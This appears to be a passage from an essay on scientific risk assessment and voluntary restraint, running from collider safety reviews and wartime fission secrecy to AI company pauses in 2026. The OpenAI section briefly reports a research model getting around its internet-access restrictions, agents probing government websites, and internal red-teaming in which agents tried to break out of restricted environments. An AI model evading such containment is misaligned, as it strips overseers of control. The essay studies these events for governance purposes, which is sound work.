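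According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton also had not told General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, or the S-1 Executive Committee, which oversaw the research. There was a brief scare when the committee found out, which helped persuade Groves to order one more check of the whole project.

Compton was right about the reactor, which ran safely that December. But if he was sure Hutchins would refuse, he knew that the person responsible for the site would have found the risk unacceptable, and that was a reason to ask him. Compton's skill in judging the hazard did not give him the right to accept it for the university, let alone for the people living nearby. His reasoning would also excuse any expert from consulting people who know less, and nearly everyone knows less about frontier AI than the researchers who build it.

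### The safety reviews of two particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. After a magazine article about the collider, readers wrote in to ask whether it could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He added that it might produce a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the ordinary matter around it and eventually consume the Earth, though he considered this implausible.

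Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) cites the judge Richard Posner's observation that all four either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for their own theories. One of them, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd and said the director feared for the laboratory's reputation if he ignored it. Three other physicists wrote a second analysis at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They too had reason to hope for a reassuring answer, because CERN was planning a similar experiment.

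#### The cosmic-ray argument

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small strangelets to survive, the collider to be able to make them, and the strangelets to be negatively charged. The team had separate reasons to think each condition unlikely.

They also looked for a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including heavy nuclei such as iron. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies like those of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

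The comparison has two gaps. Gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy as iron nuclei, and a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Moon at high speed, whereas one made in a head-on collision could be slow enough to settle and grow. The CERN group, which had found a serious weakness in the Moon argument, avoided both problems by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space, where the resulting strangelets would drift into stars and destroy them. The other group found a serious weakness in that argument too, because strangelets that decayed on the way would leave the stars intact and could still be dangerous on Earth.

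CERN's own Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised similar fears. A panel of independent experts reviewed its safety in 2003, and CERN's management later commissioned an update from five physicists, four of them on its own staff. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Because the LHC's products would move more slowly than those of cosmic rays, the review also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. If such black holes could be made and were dangerous, these stars would not have lasted as long as they have.

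The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* explains that the president of CERN's governing council then asked for a second opinion, which a panel of five physicists prepared. This was a better process than Brookhaven's, though it stayed within CERN's structure. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five people who wrote the 2008 review, had also co-written the main paper on black holes that it relied on.

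#### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to the level of risk that the RHIC reviewers seemed to find acceptable. The first version of the Brookhaven review described one result as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent worked out that this result showed the chance of destroying the Earth was at most about 1 in 10,000. The true risk could have been zero, but he argued that an upper bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the true risk was that high.

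Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, about 6 billion. The CERN group's main bound was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which comes to 120 expected deaths. The most pessimistic bound in the revised Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, comes to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By the same arithmetic, the risk that Compton reportedly found acceptable came to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in 1945.

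Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in a million. For a group of five, that is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. A global catastrophe would need a yearly chance of about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, to keep expected deaths to the same level. Counting future generations lowered his limit to 10⁻²².

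Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others at the two laboratories discussed using the natural risk of a devastating asteroid impact as a standard, which would have allowed a risk of roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

The comparison with nuclear waste is the weaker part of his case, because the acceptable level of risk depends on which policy one copies. Johnson notes that regulators sometimes accept much higher risks when the benefits seem large. The example of 120 deaths is harder to dismiss, since it only assumes that a small chance of many deaths is at least as serious as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. But it does not address the theoretical arguments, which the Brookhaven reviewers mainly relied on.

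The reviewers responded to Kent's criticism by removing the word "comfortable" from the document and declining to say what risk would be acceptable, but there is no sign that the criticism changed the experiment. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised version, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

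*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, discussing collider risk in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number describes the risk only if the reasoning behind it is correct.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include the possibility of a mistake. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of X is the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and not A". The probability of two things together equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

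P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is unsound is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is unsound adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

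#### How often such arguments fail

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that such an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. They also note that the CERN group's analysis of RHIC took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

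RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions like RHIC's are harmless. If such collisions did destroy planets, anyone still alive would be on a planet that had escaped, so survivors would see much the same evidence either way. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

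In 1954, nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo test would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Los Alamos had correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but its physicists still overlooked something important when the stakes were high.

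Simple errors matter too. Before the Cassini spacecraft flew past Earth in 1999 carrying plutonium, NASA put the chance of a software error causing an accident at 3 in a trillion, according to Johnson. Cassini passed safely, but within weeks NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some software used English units instead of metric. Kent's own paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, which Kent corrected in 2015 after Johnson queried it.

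#### What the formula cannot supply

P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, is harder to estimate, because a flaw in the argument does not create a danger. Miscounting cosmic rays, for example, doesn't make black holes any more likely to swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

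That seems too demanding for the LHC, where several different arguments would have to fail before a disaster became possible. Ord and colleagues themselves praised this approach. If physicists were wrong to think that tiny black holes evaporate, a second argument would apply, and if that failed, a third. Adding independent arguments reduces the risk that all of them are wrong, unlike adding steps to a single argument, which usually makes that argument more likely to fail.

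Critics have said that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and no more reason to fear dropping it than not dropping it. They also applied the formula to their own method and found that, even with a 90% chance that the method was wrong, the estimate in the example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Their method cannot supply reliable numbers, but it shows that a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ should not reassure anyone.

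### Safety cases and risk reports for AI

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies' risk reports serve much the same purpose, but they often give their conclusions in words rather than as probabilities. Google, for example, judged that AI had not "significantly" accelerated its research. Readers have to guess how likely such a conclusion is to be wrong.

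No physical law limits how badly an AI model could behave. The Los Alamos physicists could compare energy gains and losses even at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to make, and the experiment has not already happened billions of times in nature. They can study earlier models, but a new model may do things that its predecessors could not, including recognising that it is being tested.

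Experts also disagree about the danger itself. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, observed that leading AI scientists were on both sides, and that those who were worried gave probabilities of disaster that were "very far from tiny". A small chance of error in the argument behind a risk estimate matters a great deal when a company says that the risk is very low, but hardly matters to someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

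A safety case might imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the case is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is about 1 in 900, eleven times the stated figure. These numbers are illustrative, but a 1 in 10 chance of a serious flaw is plausible. For example, because of the error in Anthropic's scoring code, any safety argument that relied on nobody having scored the chain of thought had a false premise, even if its conclusion was right.

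Some estimates come too late to affect the decision, as with Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview. A report written afterwards can guide later decisions but cannot justify the one already made.

#### The authors want to proceed

The people who write these reports usually work for a company that wants to train or release the model, and many own shares in it. Price illustrates the effects of this pressure with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died.

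Price's general rule is that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the risk from AI that could threaten humanity. No safety case based on current methods could come close to supporting such a low figure, because the argument itself is far too likely to contain an error. Taken literally, his limit would rule out training any model that might plausibly pose such a threat.

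AI developers could reply that delay also does harm, for example by making medicines arrive later, and that a less careful competitor might go ahead anyway. These are serious arguments, but Kent's answer to a similar defence of RHIC also applies here, which is that benefits can justify taking a risk without showing that it is negligible. A company that relies on the benefits should therefore say how much risk it is asking other people to accept.

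### What a sound procedure requires

A team separate from the one that wants to proceed should try to show that the plan is dangerous. Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue" team that assesses the risk objectively and a "red" team that argues the plan is dangerous, with the two criticizing each other's work over several rounds. In an AI company, the red team would need access to the training code and a manager whose bonus does not depend on the release date. It should also repeat the most important calculations without seeing the original working. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment, which for an AI company would mean adding outside reviewers.

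The safety case should also state how likely its own argument is to be seriously wrong, and explain where that figure comes from. A company could keep a record of how many of its earlier reports relied on a premise that later proved false. The record would be short at first, and even after 20 reports in a row with no serious flaw, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. Companies could learn faster by predicting minor failures, such as how often a model will get around a restriction during its first month of internal use. If it does so ten times as often as predicted, the argument about major failures probably needs to be redone.

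The people responsible should agree on the acceptable risk before they see the test results. Companies already publish capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. These thresholds specify when to add protection, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Because nobody can calculate that risk precisely, a company should also name in advance the test results that would stop a training run or delay internal use. Otherwise, a team that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars will have to decide whether a bad result is bad enough to act on. The company's researchers should not set the limit alone, because the danger extends to people outside the company.

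Publication lets other people find mistakes. Kent could challenge Brookhaven's "comfortable margin" because the laboratory had published its review, whereas outsiders had no such opportunity with LA-602. A company may have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but it can still publish the structure of the argument, the assumed error rate and the agreed limit. It should publish these before the training run and a further assessment before internal use begins, each early enough for critics to respond and the company to change its plans.

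## Agreeing to hold off

Researchers may estimate a risk carefully and find that nobody should take it. One team can stop, but this achieves little if another team does the same work a few months later. A whole line of research stops only if almost everyone able to do it holds off, usually before any law requires them to.

Experts have tried holding off by keeping results secret, letting others read papers before publication, and agreeing to moratoriums, or temporary halts to a defined kind of work. Nuclear physicists tried secrecy in 1939, but it collapsed within weeks. They tried again in 1940, and it largely held.

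### Fission research goes quiet

Late in 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium produced barium, a much lighter element, when neutrons struck it. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nuclei were splitting. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each splitting nucleus released two or more neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a bomb.

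On 2 February 1939, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for the same neutrons. He warned that such bombs would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", and raised the possibility of holding back results. Joliot did not reply. He, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found the neutrons, and on 8 March Kowarski took their paper to the airport to get it to *Nature* in London quickly. *Nature* printed it ten days later.

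At Columbia University, Szilárd and Walter Zinn had also found the neutrons, and so had Enrico Fermi's group. Fermi disliked the idea of secrecy. By Szilárd's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi went along with his colleagues, and the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked it not to print them yet.

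The plan protected authors' credit. Journals would record when they received each paper, and authors could privately send copies to laboratories that had joined the agreement. At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf cabled this proposal to Halban. The Paris team replied that it was reasonable but came too late, because an American press service had already reported related work in Washington. When Szilárd's side tried again, Joliot cabled, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." On 22 April, *Nature* printed the Paris team's estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, about one more than the modern figure. By then the Columbia physicists had given up and let their own papers appear.

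Joliot believed in open science and wanted credit for the discovery, but he also had a practical reason to refuse. Szilárd had no official position and could not guarantee that others would stay silent. If Joliot had waited and another laboratory had published, he would have lost the credit without keeping the discovery secret.

Two days after the April paper, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives. A physicist in Göttingen wrote to the education ministry at about the same time. The timing suggests the French papers led German physicists to act sooner, though fission was a German discovery and they could probably have taken the next step themselves.

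#### Breit's committee and the graphite measurements

In the spring of 1940, with Europe at war, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a more formal arrangement through the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee, and Breit's subcommittee on uranium advised whether to print them. Henry Smyth's 1945 official history of the bomb project called the system entirely voluntary and very successful in preventing publication.

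In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of element 93, a step towards finding plutonium. British physicists were alarmed to see it in print. But Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new bomb material, and the discoverers of plutonium withheld theirs in 1941. The *Physical Review* printed these papers in 1946.

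The most consequential result that physicists withheld was probably about graphite. A reactor using natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it low enough for graphite to be usable. Szilárd asked them not to publish. Fermi thought this absurd and lost his temper, but George Pegram, who was in charge of physics at Columbia, sided with Szilárd, and Fermi accepted the decision.

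Walther Bothe was working on the same question in Heidelberg. In January 1941 he found that neutrons travelled only about half as far through graphite as he had expected, and concluded that graphite would not work. Impurities had probably spoiled the measurement, since even a trace of boron absorbs many neutrons. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway that Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. The programme never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

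Columbia's silence left Bothe's mistake uncorrected, but this may not have been what deprived Germany of its best chance of a reactor. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the problem of impurities and told the army. The historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials then chose heavy water because purifying enough graphite looked too expensive. In early 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would not affect the outcome of the war, and reduced its support.

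The secrecy clearly changed what American physicists published, and letters and withheld manuscripts show that Szilárd and Breit brought about the change. Its effect on Germany is much less certain. A published measurement from Fermi would have been more convincing than Hanle's report and might have justified the expense of purer graphite, but even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been far from building a bomb.

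The silence also led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to infer that the United States was building a bomb. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to report his conclusion.

By the second attempt, war had made the danger vivid, and most of the people who had to agree were now in one country. Papers also had to pass through a few journals whose editors cooperated, so a physicist tempted to publish could not easily do it alone. The 1939 attempt had depended entirely on the goodwill of Joliot, who worked in a competing laboratory and had strong reasons to withhold it.

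### Codes, embryos and mirror bacteria

Later groups have tried to restrain themselves under different pressures. In cryptography, the study of codes, the pressure came from the US government, which wanted researchers to publish less. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had shown in 1976 how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned a professional society that papers at its next conference might violate arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. That October Hellman presented two students' papers himself, because the students had more to lose from a prosecution. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then lifted them after protests.

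The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a settlement. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes and an advisory committee could consider disputes, but researchers would remain free to publish. George Davida, one of the two inventors, sat on the group and dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

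Many cryptographers cooperated, and the NSA seems to have objected rarely. Their cooperation is weak evidence of self-restraint, since the arrangement required very little of them. It gave the NSA early warning and may have helped researchers avoid compulsory controls, but the main ideas of public cryptography were already in print and continued to spread. When Inman suggested in 1982 that other sciences accept similar reviews, he found little enthusiasm.

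An agreement to hold off was harder to keep for human embryo editing, because one laboratory could break it and become famous. CRISPR had made it much easier to alter genes, including in ways that a child would pass on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to make babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement on the proposed use. They supported laboratory research on embryos that would not be implanted.

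In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and at least one had known of the pregnancy for months. Some had tried to dissuade him, but none spoke out publicly. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously after he announced it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm had led scientists to disapprove in private, but nobody had a duty to report him or an obvious place to do so.

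The condemnation may have deterred others for a while. But in 2025, new companies including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive set out to develop embryo editing with private money. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and press reports named OpenAI's Sam Altman among its backers. The company said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. That May, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on making babies this way. Every year since 2015, Congress has renewed a ban on American regulators considering applications to try it, but a company can look for a more permissive country.

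The people who called for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria had far less to give up. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. It could grow on nutrients that have no handedness, while immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it. If it escaped, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies to limit its spread.

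In December 2024, 38 scientists published this warning in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real. Some of them had wanted to make such cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and dropped the project.

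Adamala changed plans because of the warning, but the agreement has not faced a hard test. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a product or concede a race to a competitor. Scientists are more likely to disagree about the intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, for example, would help chemists make long-lasting drugs, but it would also be one of the most important parts of a mirror cell.

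### Why the number of groups matters

Simple arithmetic helps explain why some of these agreements were so fragile. If *n* groups could each do the forbidden work, and each independently holds off with probability *p*, the probability that they all hold off is *pⁿ*.

If each group independently has a 90% chance of holding off, the chance that five groups all hold off is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20 groups, it falls to 12%. For 20 groups to have a 90% chance of all holding off, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable. The chance also falls over time. If each group has a 90% chance of holding off each year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance that five groups all hold off for five years is only 7%.

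Real groups influence one another, and the direction of the influence makes a large difference. The following figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | All of 5 groups hold | All of 20 groups hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each group independently holds with probability 90% | 59% | 12% |
| The same, but others notice and stop 80% of attempted breaches | 90% | 67% |
| One funder pays everyone and enforces the rule with probability 80%; otherwise each group holds with probability 50% | 81% | 80% |
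| Fear of rivals lowers each group's probability to 80% | 33% | 1% |

Visibility helps if somebody can act on what they see. In the second case, groups attempt breaches as often as in the first, but only one in five attempts succeeds, so each group is effectively 98% reliable. Knowing about a planned breach may help very little without a way to act on it, as the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans found.

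With the shared funder, each group still holds off 90% of the time, because the funder enforces the rule 80% of the time and the group holds off in half of the remaining cases. The chance that all 20 groups hold off, however, rises from 12% to 80%, because their decisions now depend mostly on the funder's. But if the funder stops enforcing the rule, about ten of the 20 groups break it at once. Public grants later supported the rules on recombinant DNA in this way, and cooperative journal editors had a similar effect in 1940. In embryo editing, private investors weaken this effect.

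Rivalry weakens an agreement even before anyone breaks it. Suppose a laboratory will hold off only if it thinks there is a better than 50% chance that all the others will too. With five groups, the chance that the other four all hold off is 66%, so it stays in the agreement. With 20 groups, the chance that the other 19 all hold off is 14%, so it leaves, as does every group that reasons the same way. Joliot was in roughly this position in 1939. Groups that can check on one another have less to fear, but they can also react faster when one of them defects.

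The model treats one breach as total failure. That is about right for a published secret or an escaped organism, but too strict when a partial delay still has value. If three of five AI companies slow down, their systems may be safer and governments may gain some time, even if the other two continue.

### What AI company staff asked for in July 2026

Frontier AI has few groups by this measure, but they compete intensely, have no shared funder and do much of their work out of sight. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

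The statement asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and an archived copy lists 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Anca Dragan of Google, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

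These people could slow much of frontier research on their own, but the statement does not commit them to doing so. As Stan points out, it does not call for a pause now. It specifies no event that would trigger a slowdown, no kind of training run that would have to stop, and no penalty for a company that continued. The signatories did not promise to refuse any work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

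Schulman also gave the best reason to think the statement matters. He signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. This might persuade a company that its rivals are less determined to race than it had feared, though in the arithmetic above it would not directly make any company more reliable. That persuasion is useful only if the companies then agree on something they can check.

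In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The 2026 statement is a more modest request, and probably a better one, for the tools that might have given them that confidence. It is unclear whether the statement will lead to those tools. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, and then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

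### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI halted some of its own work more than once in 2026. Headlines about a pause in "training" refer to several different measures, which the company's posts help distinguish.

The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, explains that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

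Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

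The 18 August post also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that work on products also continued. Shepparton News noted that the company did not answer when asked when the two weeks began.

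A different halt made headlines in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported it on 26 September, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But OpenAI's incident report, summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), links the halt to another event, on 20 September, when a research model got around restrictions on its internet access. The suspension covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned to start again with a fresh run.

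| When | What OpenAI halted | How long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet through tools | Some work resumed fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with no public start date |
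| Before 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Announced 25 September | Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |

Training resumed six days after the September announcement and 11 days after the incident. OpenAI gave the restart date on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know the date much sooner.

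The halts changed how OpenAI works. In August it introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. During the September halt it set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws they found. Its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes moving this work into an "offline world". OpenAI accepted these burdens without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though almost all the evidence about the halts comes from the company itself.

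#### Who decided

OpenAI made these decisions itself, and no regulator or agreement with other companies required them. Its August posts say only that "we" paused, and press reports also attribute the September halt to the company. Nobody has publicly established who gave the order.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's formal safety procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, which leaves the leadership to judge what is sufficient. The existence of this procedure is not evidence that the group or the committee ordered the September halt.

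Day-to-day practice may differ. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many routine security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Since August, research, safety and security staff have also had some authority to stop individual runs. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This rule is more specific than anything the company has published about who can halt or restart frontier training as a whole.

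### Whether a pause helps the least careful

The main argument against one company pausing alone is that others would keep going. Anthropic warned in an essay quoted by Felstead that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" and leave everyone less safe. It argued that a unilateral pause would change which company leads without producing the missing public deliberation. Several companies had earlier promised to pause under certain conditions, then weakened or dropped those promises, partly for similar reasons.

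Pachocki made another version of the argument in September. He thought the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against dangerous AI, for example by securing important computer systems before attackers have equally capable models. If the careful companies stop, they may fall behind on defence as well as on products.

These arguments have some merit, but they can be abused. Each company may believe that it is more careful than its competitors, though they cannot all be right, and if each continues for that reason, they all race. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described how the two leading American companies diverged in August. OpenAI halted part of its work. Anthropic had said it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too, but it maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing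 to sell shares to the public.

Competitors usually need months to catch up, so a pause of one or two weeks is unlikely to hand the lead to a reckless rival, though a pause of a year might well. A leader that slows down may also slow its followers, because they copy its methods and train on its models' outputs. This effect is weaker when a rival has plenty of computing power and ideas of its own.

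A company may lose researchers if it does not pause. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, caution can help a company compete for the few people who can do the work. He also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

Despite the case for defence, Pachocki considered racing "at all costs" absurd given the stakes. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. This position seems the most reasonable, since a company can pause briefly on its own to fix a specific problem, but a long pause probably needs other companies to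 join.

#### What a joint pause would need

The pause described in Anthropic's essay would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who judges.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor would make breaches more visible and tie the companies' decisions together, much as a shared funder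 does.

In the United States, such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, and courts usually find agreements to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a company pausing on its own runs little risk, because there is no agreement. The risk grows as companies add commitments, inspections and penalties, which are the features most likely to make companies keep to a pause. Safety might not be an adequate defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

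In September, Altman backed Amodei's call for slower development, and TechSpot reported that his support had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Even a company that expected to win might prefer to avoid years in court and the risk of triple damages.

Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because it could be used to hide ordinary collusion. He suggests that the government publish guidance on which safety agreements are acceptable. A cleaner solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

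## Turning a pause into rules

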